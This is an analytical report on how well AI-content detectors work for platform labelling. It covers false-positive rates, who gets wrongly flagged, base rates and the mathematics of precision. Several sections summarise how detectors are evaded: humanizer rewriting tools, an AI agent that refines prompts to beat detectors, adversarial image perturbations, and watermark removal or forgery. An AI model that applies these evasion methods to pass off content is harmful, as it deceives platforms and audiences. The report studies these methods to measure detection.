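A classifier that wrongly flags none of 495 passages could still have a true rate of wrong flags of up to about 0.6%. With none in 9,687 texts, that limit falls to about 0.03%. All these rates also come from text that nobody had tried to disguise. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author's style, the tools missed 10% to 18% of the passages.

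Old texts make good human-written controls because AI can't have written them, but a general-purpose model might recognise their age and judge them human for that reason. Desai and colleagues checked this by replacing every year in 190 dated documents with 2026. Three leading models each changed at most four verdicts on any question, no more than they changed when given the same test twice.

Results on recent writing are harder to interpret. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that appeared after its release and that Pangram judged to be human-written. Nobody can verify who wrote them, so some of the flags may be correct. The same is true of the 9% to 15% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Karr and colleagues found flagged in their original form. As AI writing spreads, current false-positive rates get harder to measure, because researchers have fewer texts that they can be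 sure a person wrote unaided.

Good tools also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a check of 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero's labels differed from Pangram's on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero human.

### What goes wrong without any attempt to deceive

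**Compression and resizing.** Detectors seem to make more errors when images differ from their training data, whether the quality is higher or lower. Vendors often blame false positives on compression and resizing. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that both can cause wrong flags, and ScamAI's co-founder said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. But the position paper *Deepfakes* (2025) found that most detectors coped well with small, compressed pictures from the web, which resemble their training data, and got much worse on raw iPhone photographs. Because results may differ before and after compression, a platform should measure error rates at the same point in the upload process where it runs its classifier.

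Heavier image processing on phones did not consistently lead to more wrong flags in the *LAION-Mobile* data. Of the twelve detectors, two flagged photographs from phones with heavier processing more often, and four flagged them less often. But almost none of the photographs came from phones released after 2020, so the question is still open for the phones most people now carry, which merge several exposures and clean up noise with neural networks.

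**Cropping and re-recording.** Some of the circulating fakes that Yu and colleagues collected were embedded in a post or a collage. Cropping away the surroundings raised the average detection rate of image detectors on these fakes by 5 percentage points. It lowered the rate of general-purpose models by 13 points, because those models had relied partly on captions and visible watermarks. Academic audio detectors had equal error rates of 38% to 56% on speech that researchers had played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, roughly what happens when someone films a television.

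**New generators.** A classifier learns only from the generators its developers had examples of. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, the detector was right about 94.5% of clips overall but only about 84% for two families of speech generator, one of which dominates current open-source systems. Meta continuously collects new AI posts and retrains its classifier to keep up, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is reactive and may lag behind new models.

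The best results for text detection come from passages far longer than a typical caption or comment. The abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test averaged about 180 words, and GPTZero caught 84% of the fully AI-written ones, compared with 99% of Epoch AI's 500-word passages. The two tests also differed in subject and prompt, so length may not be the only cause. Most tools come with a recommended minimum length, and a platform that ran one on comments would be using it in conditions where no one has shown that it works.

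Before scoring the admissions essays, Isley and colleagues removed headers, pasted-in questions and stray formatting. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of which had been classified as AI before the cleanup. Meta similarly found that its own classifier sometimes flagged human-made posts because their text mentioned AI tools.

Classifiers make the largest errors on text that mixes human and AI work, partly because people disagree about the right answer. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. A teacher who bans AI might call those flags correct, while an author whose journal allows language editing would call them false positives.

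The same happens with pictures. When the NewsGuard reporters asked AI tools to brighten 15 war photographs and blur unnecessary details, two detectors flagged 27% of the results and ScamAI flagged 93%. India's and Meta's rules exempt minor edits, so most of ScamAI's flags would lead to labels on photographs that don't require them.

Detectors also miss small edits that change an image's meaning. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of their AI-edited images. In 17 of these pairs, most models classified both versions as real. One of the edits had removed two parked vehicles from a picture that someone then submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone.

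### Whose work gets wrongly flagged

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The flagged essays used more predictable words. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors wrongly flagged far fewer of them.

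That finding no longer describes the leading commercial tools. Isley and colleagues found no difference in false positives between international and domestic applicants, or for applicants who had submitted English test scores. These were strong candidates writing essays of 250 to 500 words, so the result may not extend to weaker writers or shorter texts. Pangram claims a false-positive rate of 0.032% on 25,021 texts by non-native speakers. It lists GPTZero's rate as 1.1%, but that is one wrong flag in 91 texts. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI checks to schools, reported a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), but most social media posts are far shorter than that.

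The same paper notes that readers and software may also wrongly flag autistic people's writing as AI-generated. The evidence for this is anecdotal so far.

In independent tests, detectors perform much worse outside English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured error rates for two freely available detectors, using web pages from before 2022 as human controls. For an open version of Pangram, they estimated the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 100 points for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. The difference was 58 to 97 points on English pages, depending on the kind of page, but only 37 in other languages. The other detector, Binoculars, caught only 15% of AI texts in a multilingual test.

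Pangram's commercial model may do better, and the company reports no false positives in Chinese or Vietnamese. But Visokay and colleagues found that the errors of the commercial and open versions are closely related. Since China's labelling rules cover text, platforms there would need an independent test in Chinese before relying on that claim.

False positive rates also vary by genre. In the Epoch AI test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of fiction passages but about 1% of blog posts and scientific writing, and fiction accounted for 16 of its 19 false positives. If a writing platform used this tool, a novelist would be about ten times as likely as a science blogger to be wrongly flagged, so the overall rate of 4% would understate the novelist's risk and overstate the blogger's. A second comparison, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026),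 also found that Originality.ai catches more AI text but flags more human text.

Academic subjects differ in a similar way. Among recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. After the same model had lightly edited all the abstracts, Pangram flagged 92% in theology and 74% in chemistry, so the difference may not come only from theologians using AI more. Abstracts with long words and formal academic vocabulary tended to score higher, while those with numbers and symbols tended to score lower. Some people are therefore at greater risk of being flagged because of what they write about.

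War photographers may be especially likely to have their pictures misclassified. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause wrong results, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. These are also the pictures people most want to dispute as fake. When the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to disprove rumours of his death, Hive's tool gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Users then shared that score as evidence that he was dead.

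## Allowing for users who disguise AI content

Developers usually test a classifier on unaltered AI-generated files, but a platform runs it on files whose uploaders did not declare AI use. Some of those uploaders have tried to hide that they used AI.

Declaration rules widen this gap. Creators who lose little from a label are the most likely to declare, and they also have the least reason to disguise their files. When they declare, the undeclared pool loses the AI files that are easiest to detect, and the AI files that remain come disproportionately from people with a reason to hide AI use. The detection rate on undeclared content can therefore fall well below the rate on a benchmark, even if the classifier works as its developers promised.

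Wu and colleagues sort creators this way in their model, but they capture only half of the effect because they assume the platform is equally likely to catch every concealer, however hard each one tries to avoid detection.

### Who stays in the undeclared pool

Careless users forget the declaration question, misread it or repost a video they believe is real. They upload the file without altering it, so a check for marks catches it unless an earlier platform has removed the marks, and a classifier catches many of the rest.

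Creators who fear losing their audience prefer not to declare content they know is AI-generated. Most will probably disguise it in an easy way, such as deleting metadata or putting a text through a rewriting tool. Deleting metadata does not remove an invisible watermark or the patterns that a classifier uses.

Organised deceivers, such as scammers and propagandists, can choose a generator that leaves no marks. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* that anyone can run an open-weight generator, whose files are public, without a watermark. Deceivers can also test a file on public detectors before posting it. Checks on the file will seldom catch them, so the platform depends more on outside evidence, such as reports from viewers who know the place shown, or several accounts posting the same clip at the same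 time.

The table splits the 100 undeclared AI items from the earlier example into these groups. The split is hypothetical, but the flags still total 80.

| Users | Undeclared AI items | Flagged | What catches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 60 | 57 (95%) | Marks in the file, then the classifier |
| Avoiding a loss of audience | 30 | 21 (70%) | Surviving watermarks and the classifier |
| Organised deceivers | 10 | 2 (20%) | Mostly reports and investigations, not file checks |
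| Total | 100 | 80 (80%) | |

A benchmark of unaltered files resembles the careless group, so the detection rate measured on it would be about 95%. If a clearer question on the upload form persuades 40 of the 60 careless users to declare, the checks flag 42 of the remaining 60 AI items, or 70%, although the classifier is the same and nobody has become better at disguising AI content. The platform is still better off, because misses fall from 20 to 18.

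Rijsbosch and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their audit. Platforms labelled 61% of the researchers' test uploads, but only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified in searches on subjects such as war and elections. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Disguise is only one possible reason for the difference. Many of the deepfakes had probably lost their marks on another platform, and the researchers also counted convincing fakes people could have made without AI.

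### Disguised text

Commercial rewriting tools reword AI text so that classifiers score it as human. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026), an AI agent instead refined rewriting instructions to evade particular detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used an open rewriting model to reword AI versions of US government texts. The best detector in that study was Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers.

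The table puts these results beside tests by Karr and colleagues, Epoch AI and the Becker Friedman Institute.

| Test | Detector | Disguise | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker Friedman Institute, 2025 | Pangram | Commercial tool | 98–100% | Close to 100% on long passages, slightly lower on short ones |
| Becker Friedman Institute, 2025 | Originality.ai | Commercial tool | 96–100% | 79–95% |
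| Becker Friedman Institute, 2025 | GPTZero | Commercial tool | 93–100% | Mostly half or less |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | Another commercial tool | 81–87% | 2–3% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | Another commercial tool | 56–62% | 4% |
| Ren and colleagues | Pangram | Instructions refined against it | 96% | 27% |
| Wang and colleagues | Jev | Open rewriting model | 73% | 57% |
| Epoch AI | Three commercial tools | Imitating an author's style | 99–100% | 82–90% |

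The detector Pangram withstood one commercial tool in 2025 and failed almost completely against another in 2026, so a vendor's claim to resist "humanizers" means little unless the vendor names the tool. Wang and colleagues examined an October 2026 leaderboard on which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 tools. The average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.13 for the lowest-scoring tool to 0.96 for the highest. The lowest-scoring tool had defeated both detectors in the test by Karr and colleagues. Detector companies may have since improved at detecting its output, or it may work better on academic abstracts than on the leaderboard's essays and marketing copy.

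Disguise can also make dishonest users less likely to be flagged than honest ones. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that an AI model had only polished, but fewer than 4% of AI texts that had gone through the rewriting tool. If a platform used only this detector, people who left the AI's wording in place would be more than 16 times as likely to be flagged as people who used the tool to disguise it.

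Jev's figures come from a cut-off that the researchers set on the test texts themselves, so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts. At a cut-off of 0.5, Jev wrongly flagged 24% of them. The four other detectors in that test caught at most 8% of the AI drafts and at most 20% of the reworded versions.

### Disguised images and watermarks

In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned advice from public websites into 156 simple image-processing tools and tried each on 105 AI images. A tool succeeded if any of up to five settings made a detector classify the image as real. The table gives the share of the 105 images that each detector still caught, assuming that images it originally missed stayed missed.

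| Detector | Unaltered | After the average tool | After the most effective tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 96% | 93% | 52% |
| SIDA-13B | 94% | 90% | 70% |
| AIDE | 81% | 62% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69% | 54% | 23% |
| FakeShield | 61% | 54% | 32% |
| CommForensics | 46% | 36% | 2% |

Tools that worked well against one detector often did little against another, so a user who doesn't know which classifier a platform runs can't easily pick the right tool. By combining eight of the strongest tools, the researchers could disguise more than 80% of the images each detector had caught, but they allowed up to 1,275 attempts per image. FakeVLM's resistance is less impressive than it looks, because it also flagged half the real photographs as fake in Yu and colleagues' test of circulating fakes.

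Hashmi and colleagues tried a much stronger attack, which calculates image changes that people can't see but that push a detector towards the wrong answer. All 20 detectors they tested fell below 2% accuracy. Accuracy that low means the detectors got real photographs wrong too, so someone could use the same method to discredit a genuine picture. The attacker usually needs a copy of the detector or a close substitute, so a platform gets some protection from keeping its classifier private.

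The same researchers found that video detectors performed poorly even without an attack. No detector had an AUC above 0.615 on 100 videos from outside the laboratory. For audio, the closest evidence is the test of replayed speech, in which re-recording alone left academic detectors performing close to chance.

Invisible watermarks hold up better against ordinary handling. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) applied 34 kinds of alteration to images carrying 32 different watermarks, with detection set to wrongly flag one unmarked image in 10,000. Many recent watermarks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, which cover much of what careless users and platforms do to a file, but none survived every alteration. Changes to the picture's geometry defeated many of them, and rebuilding the picture did the most damage. Watermarks built in as the image is generated resisted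 rebuilding best, but they exist only where the AI company cooperates.

Removing a watermark makes a miss more likely but doesn't cause a false positive. Forging a watermark on a genuine picture does cause one, and the platform would then have what looks like strong evidence that the picture is AI-generated.

### How long retraining helps

Evaders can adjust their text until it passes a detector, and the developer then needs examples of the new disguise before retraining. Ren and colleagues tested three rounds of this on sentences from scientific abstracts, using small classifiers they had trained themselves. Before each new round, they retrained the classifier on all the AI text from earlier rounds. An AI agent searched for rewriting instructions that would get AI text past the classifier. It needed more attempts each round but always found instructions that worked. In the last round, the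 retrained classifier caught only 49% of the AI sentences.

Another method caught 99%. It retrains on the incoming texts, without knowing who wrote them, and on known human writing, and learns to pick out the texts that don't resemble the human writing. Both methods wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences, which is far too many for a platform, though a larger model that judged whole posts would probably do better.

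The adaptive method works because many people use the same few tools, so their disguised texts resemble one another. Large platforms receive many such texts. But the method can learn little from a single post disguised in an unusual way.

A classifier can miss text from a new model even when no one has tried to disguise it. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Pangram classified only 34% of the model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted in tests by Ren and colleagues. Pangram itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4 text, and the difference may come from the length of the texts or the prompts. Detection improved greatly with Pangram's next version in May.

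Image detectors have become less accurate over a longer period. Hashmi and colleagues compared the best detectors available when each of ten generators came out. The best detector's accuracy fell from 99.5% on generators from 2022 to 76% on those from 2026, even though a better detector replaced the previous best twice.

Retraining can also cause more honest users to be wrongly flagged. Pangram says that several of its internal models detect reworded AI text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they wrongly flag more human writing. The shortage of recent texts that are certainly human-written affects training as well as testing. To test the effect of using old human examples, Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on text from 2010. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020.

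### What the theoretical limits show

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that the best possible detector weakens as AI text and human text become more alike. The proof measures their difference by total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

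Ren and colleagues state the limit in terms of balanced accuracy, which cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2. In terms of the detection rate and the false-positive rate, that means:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

If the distance were 0.4, a platform that accepted a false-positive rate of 1% could catch at most 41% of AI texts with any detector. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) draws the strongest conclusion from this limit, calling detection a "transient phenomenon" that will end once models imitate human writing closely enough.

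By the same inequality, a detector's results also set a minimum for the distance. In the last round of the contest, the adaptive method caught 99% of the disguised sentences and wrongly flagged about 10% of the human ones, so the distance was at least about 0.89. The disguised text still differed a great deal from human writing, and the retrained classifier that caught 49% failed to use that difference. So far, the evasion results are better evidence about particular classifiers than about the theoretical limit.

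The limit also depends on how much text the detector is given. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a proof that, unless the two sources are identical, the distance between collections of their texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. This favours judging accounts by many posts. Suppose a classifier flags 27% of disguised AI posts and 1% of human ones, and the platform acts only when the classifier flags at least three of an account's 20 posts. The platform would catch about 94% of accounts that post only disguised AI content, and wrongly act against about one human account in 1,000.

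That calculation treats errors as random. If the classifier misread one artist's style and flagged 20% of that artist's pictures, the platform would have a 79% chance of acting against the artist. Checking more posts makes verdicts more reliable on average, but it also makes the platform more likely to wrongly act against an artist whose style the classifier consistently misreads.

Hashmi and colleagues argue that no one can determine where an image came from by its content alone, because a generator can sometimes reproduce an authentic image exactly. Their method certifies an image as real only if no known generator can closely reproduce it, with a cut-off that wrongly certifies at most 1% of generated images. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, 1,116 passed when tested against a generator from 2022, but only 55 to 79 passed when tested against generators from 2024. A photographer could therefore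 seldom prove from the image alone that it was genuine.

These limits don't apply to signed credentials or a platform's own records, which don't depend on what the content looks like. They also don't apply to a watermark, as long as it survives, because a watermark is a difference added on purpose.

### Whether imperfect checks still deter

Classifiers may still encourage people to declare AI use, even though determined users can defeat them. Many people who don't declare are careless or only mildly motivated, and if disguising AI use takes even a little effort, they may find it easier to declare it.

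Casual attempts to disguise AI content often fail. In the test by Li and colleagues, the average tool got only 3% to 23% of previously detected images past the detectors. Light rewording can even make AI text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports a test in which a small AI model reworded ChatGPT answers. Every detector then separated them from human writing at least as well as before, apparently because the small model had added patterns of its own. Heavier rewording moved scores towards the cut-off, but not clearly into the human range.

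Disguising AI content can also damage it. Wang and colleagues found that each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped a number, a name or quoted words in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most changes were to quoted words, and many of those were harmless, but ten of the tools changed or dropped numbers or names in at least a fifth of the documents. Someone posting a news summary or a product description would have to check every rewrite.

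Many people don't seem to disguise AI text. GPTZero flagged about a third of the 2025 admissions essays that Isley and colleagues tested, although the applicants had a strong motive to hide AI use. They may not have expected a check, so this result shows how common undisguised AI text is, not that detection deters people. A direct test of deterrence would have to follow users on a live platform before and after it began checking, and none of these studies did.

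The cost of disguising AI content would probably deter hobbyists more than businesses that post in volume. The creator in the earlier example earns 0.60 by declaring and 0.51 by hiding when the platform catches 60% of concealers and imposes a penalty of 0.3. If disguise cut the chance of detection to 20%, hiding would earn 0.84 before the cost of the disguise. The creator would then declare only if disguising the post cost more than 0.24, about a quarter of what an unlabelled post is worth. For a hobbyist's video, an hour's work would probably cost more than that. For a business that posts hundreds of videos a month, a subscription to a disguising tool would cost almost nothing per post.

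## Calculating how many flags will be wrong

A platform's precision depends on its detection rate, its false-positive rate, and how much undeclared AI content there is.

### The formula

A platform checks *N* undeclared uploads, of which a fraction *b* are AI-generated. Its checks have a detection rate of *d* and a false-positive rate of *w*.

The pool contains *bN* AI-generated items, and the platform flags a share *d* of them, which gives *bdN* correct flags. It also contains (1 − *b*)*N* human-made items, and the platform flags a share *w* of those, which gives (1 − *b*)*wN* wrong flags. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, so *N* cancels out:

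precision = b·d / [b·d + (1 − b)·w]

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives a version that is easier to use by hand:

correct flags / wrong flags = [b / (1 − b)] × [d / w]

The first bracket is the number of AI items in the pool for each human-made one. The second is how many times more likely the checks are to flag an AI item than a human-made one. In the earlier example of 1,000 uploads, the brackets are 1/8 and 16, which multiply to give two correct flags for every wrong one.

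A platform can improve the second bracket with a better classifier or a stricter cut-off. The first bracket depends on what users upload and how many of them declare AI-generated content.

### Ten million uploads a day

Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day, of which 20% are AI-generated, and users declare 60% of those. Removing the 1.2 million declared items leaves 800,000 AI items and 8 million human-made ones, so the base rate of AI content among the remaining uploads is 9.1%. Suppose also that the platform's checks have a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be better than any image detector achieved on the circulating fakes described earlier. The checks would produce 640,000 correct flags and 80,000 wrong ones, a precision of 89%.

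The table changes only the share of AI uploads that users declare, except in the last row, where disguise also cuts the detection rate to 50%. It assumes that nobody declares human-made work as AI.

| AI uploads declared | Base rate in the pool | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1,600,000 | 80,000 | 95% | 400,000 |
| 60% | 9.1% | 640,000 | 80,000 | 89% | 160,000 |
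| 80% | 4.8% | 320,000 | 80,000 | 80% | 80,000 |
| 95% | 1.2% | 80,000 | 80,000 | 50% | 20,000 |
| 95%, with disguise | 1.2% | 50,000 | 80,000 | 38% | 50,000 |

As in the smaller example, better compliance reduces only the number of correct flags. Wrong flags stay at 80,000 a day, or about 29 million a year, and at 95% compliance about half of all flags are wrong.

The last row is the more realistic picture of high compliance, because the people who still don't declare are the most likely to disguise their files. Even so, viewers are much better off than at 60% compliance, because misses fall from 160,000 to 50,000. A platform that published only its precision would seem to be getting worse as more users declared their AI-generated content.

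At the declaration rate of roughly 23% estimated earlier, the same checks would have a precision of 94%. A platform's flags can therefore look reliable partly because so few of its users declare their AI-generated content.

### How low the false-positive rate would have to be

A precision of 90% allows at most one wrong flag for every nine correct ones. If uploaders declare 60% of AI uploads, the limit is about 71,000 wrong flags among 8 million human-made uploads, a false-positive rate of 0.89%. If they declare 95%, the limit is about 8,900, a rate of 0.11%. If disguising AI content also cuts the detection rate to 50%, the highest allowable false-positive rate falls to 0.07%.

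Published error rates give very different results when applied to these two pools:

| Detector and test | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision, 60% declared | Precision, 95% declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518, circulating fake images | 1.7% | 23% | 58% | 14% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, the same images | 1.6% | 60% | 79% | 32% |
| Meta's classifier, posts on its own platforms | About 2% | 85% | 81% | 35% |
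| Originality.ai, passages of 500 words | 4% | 99% | 71% | 24% |
| Pangram 4.1, English texts | At most about 0.03% | 97% | Over 99% | 98% |

Only the last detector reaches 90% in either case, and that was on English text nobody had tried to disguise. None of the image results comes close to 90% once most users declare their AI-generated content. The last column is also optimistic because it doesn't account for disguise.

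Vendors advertise lower false-positive rates than most outside tests find. Pangram reports a rate of 1 in 10,000 for its own tool and says that Turnitin advertises 1 in 200 and other tools between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100. Pangram competes with these companies, but *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, gives an even higher rate for Turnitin at its launch, about 1%. A rate of 1 in 200 would be low enough for the platform with 60% of AI uploads declared, but more than four times too high for the one with 95%.

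The choice of detector can matter more than any of this. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same academic texts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced much of the writing. False-positive rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, and were highest for detectors that rely on how predictable the words are. A detector that flags everything has a precision equal to the base rate, or 1.2% in the pool with high compliance.

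### How much uploaded content AI makes

The 20% in the example is an assumption. Nobody outside the big social platforms knows the true share, and the published estimates measure different things.

*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports how many posts GPTZero's browser extension labelled AI while its users scrolled through their feeds. Staff at the video-editing company Kapwing counted low-quality AI videos by hand for *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Rijsbosch and colleagues annotated posts they found through keyword searches, and Visokay and colleagues estimated how many web pages contain text that AI wrote or edited. ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* gives figures from the French music streaming service Deezer, which counts the new tracks that its own detector identifies as fully AI-generated.

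| Source | What it counts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | Posts in the feeds of GPTZero's users on five platforms | July–October 2026 | 18% |
| Kapwing | The first 500 videos TikTok showed a new account | May 2026 | 59% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | 500 posts from keyword searches on four platforms | August 2026 | 28% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
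| ChannelNews | Tracks uploaded to Deezer each day | April 2026 | 44% |

The formula needs a share of uploads, and only Deezer's figure is one. Most of the others depend on what a recommendation system showed, which can differ widely from what people upload. Deezer reports that fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, although nearly 90,000 arrive each day and make up more than half of deliveries on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). On TikTok the difference may be in the opposite direction, if AI videos make up a larger share of what new accounts see than of what people upload.

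Estimates for the same platform can also differ. GPTZero's extension labelled about 5% of YouTube posts as AI, but Kapwing counted 21% when it tried its new-account test on YouTube Shorts. The extension's users see feeds tailored to their interests, while Kapwing's account had no history. GPTZero also sells AI detection, so it benefits from a high estimate, though its figure here is the lower one.

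The annotated sample comes closest to a careful count, but it isn't representative. A fifth of the posts came from searches for terms such as "deepfake" and "aigenerated", which raises the AI share. But the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, and they regard their figures as a lower bound.

In the same sample, the researchers judged 141 of the 500 posts to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered, but only 75 posts met their reading of the EU's criteria for a deepfake. If a platform had to label only deepfakes and its classifier flagged exactly those 141 posts, at most 53% of its flags would be on posts that needed a label.

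### Different base rates on one platform

The base rate can vary widely between kinds of content on the same platform, so a single rate for the whole platform leaves out large differences. On TikTok, Kapwing checked 10,742 videos on the pages of popular tags and found AI shares from 1.3% in fashion to 57.4% in children's content. Rates also differ between platforms. GPTZero's extension classified 42% of the LinkedIn posts it checked as AI, compared with 25% on Facebook and 13% on X.

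Suppose those two shares applied to uploads, creators declared 60% of AI videos, and the platform checked every video in the same way. In children's content, 98% of flags would be right. In fashion, only 30% would be, and the rest would fall on videos made without AI. The risk of a wrong flag on each human-made upload would be 1% in both categories, but a reviewer should give much less weight to a flag on a fashion video.

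Deezer's music uploads show the effect of a high base rate. Its April figures, 75,000 AI tracks a day and 44% of uploads, imply about 95,000 human-made tracks a day. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 950 wrong flags a day, and nearly 99% of flags would be right. Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a page for business customers, claims a rate below 0.01%, which would mean fewer than ten wrong flags a day. Deezer (2026) also advertises 99.8% accuracy on fully AI-generated music, which is compatible with that rate if nearly all the detector's errors are misses.

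The labels listeners see would be less reliable than that 99%. If AI tracks account for 2% of streams, and people play wrongly flagged songs as often as other human-made ones, then at a 1% false-positive rate, about a third of the streams labeled as AI would be of human-made music. At Deezer's claimed rate, about half a percent would be.

### A base rate that keeps moving

Estimates of how much content is AI-generated go out of date quickly. *Machines in the Crowd?* reviews earlier work that put AI text at about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, and AI images at under 0.5% of image posts through late 2023. Fully AI-generated tracks were 10% of Deezer's uploads at the start of 2025, 18% that April, 28% that September (Deezer, *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated*, 2025) and 44% seven months later.

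Growth in AI content raises precision, while growth in declarations lowers it. If *s* is the share of all uploads that are AI-generated and *c* is the share of those that users declare, the earlier ratio becomes:

correct flags / wrong flags = [s / (1 − s)] × (1 − c) × [d / w]

If AI's share of uploads rose from 20% to 44%, the platform in the example could keep its precision of 89% until users declared about 87% of AI uploads. Among music services, *c* can vary widely by policy. According to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*, Spotify shows AI credits only when artists disclose AI use through their label or distributor, and Apple Music asks labels and distributors to declare it. Deezer relies on its own detector. If Deezer required declarations and most uploaders complied, far fewer of the tracks left for the detector would be AI-generated,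 and its false-positive rate would matter much more than it does now.

### How uncertainty carries through

The share of items that a detector flags is not the base rate, because it includes wrong flags and leaves out misses. If *a* is the flagged share, then *a* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*w*, and solving for *b* gives:

b = (a − w) / (d − w)

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applies it to scientific papers. One of the study's two methods attributed 13.1% of computer science review papers from 2020 to 2022 to AI, although almost none could have been AI-written. Without a correction, the same error would have inflated the estimates for later years.

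False positives distort low estimates the most. GPTZero's extension flagged about 5% of posts on Reddit. If it caught nearly all AI posts, the true share of AI posts would be about 4% with a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 2% with a rate of 3%.

Visokay and colleagues let their detectors' error rates vary with language, domain type and page length, and included the remaining uncertainty about those rates in their final interval. Their estimate of 24% has a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. For pages with no English, where the detectors are weaker, the interval is 15.4% to 18.4%, which is twice as wide even though the estimated share is smaller.

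Uncertainty about a platform's false-positive rate becomes much more serious as compliance improves. Suppose a platform tests its checks on 1,000 human-made uploads and wrongly flags ten. The true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The table shows how this range affects precision if the platform knows how many uploads it flagged and that its detection rate is 80%.

| True false-positive rate | Precision with 720,000 flags (60% declared) | Precision with 160,000 flags (95% declared) |
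|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% | 75% |
| 1% | 89% | 50% |
| 1.5% | 83% | 25% |

If users declare 60% of their AI-generated content, the platform can say that most of its flags are right whichever rate is true, but if they declare 95%, it can't tell whether most are right or wrong.

Errors in the assumed share of AI uploads have a similar effect. If AI made 10% of uploads instead of 20%, precision would be 78% with 60% of them declared and 31% with 95% declared. If AI made 30%, the figures would be 93% and 63%.

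Checking a sample by hand would give only a rough estimate of precision. Among 500 random uploads from the pool with 95% declared, a reviewer who made no mistakes would find about six AI items. Sampling error alone would leave a range of about 0.4% to 2.6% for the base rate and 26% to 68% for precision. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and they can't always reach a decision. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not decide on 14 of their 500 posts, or 2.8%, so doubtful cases could outnumber AI-generated ones in a pool like this.

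### The risk to people who post often

Precision describes flags. A creator who never uses AI cares more about the chance of getting a wrong flag at all, which grows with every post. If each post has a chance *w* of a wrong flag and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in *n* posts is:

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

Someone who posts four times a week makes about 200 posts a year. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that person has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong flag in a year, and would get two on average.

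| False-positive rate | 20 posts | 200 posts | 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.11% | 2% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

The middle row uses the false-positive rate that gave 90% precision when 95% of AI uploads were declared. At that rate, one in five of these creators would still get a wrong flag within a year. To keep the risk below 5%, the platform would need a false-positive rate of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

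Christopher S. Penn's *AI Detectors and the Hidden Cost of False Accusations* (2026) makes the same calculation for American college students. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, a student who hands in 60 pieces of work a year has a 1.2% chance of at least one wrong flag. Across 18 million students, that is more than 200,000 people.

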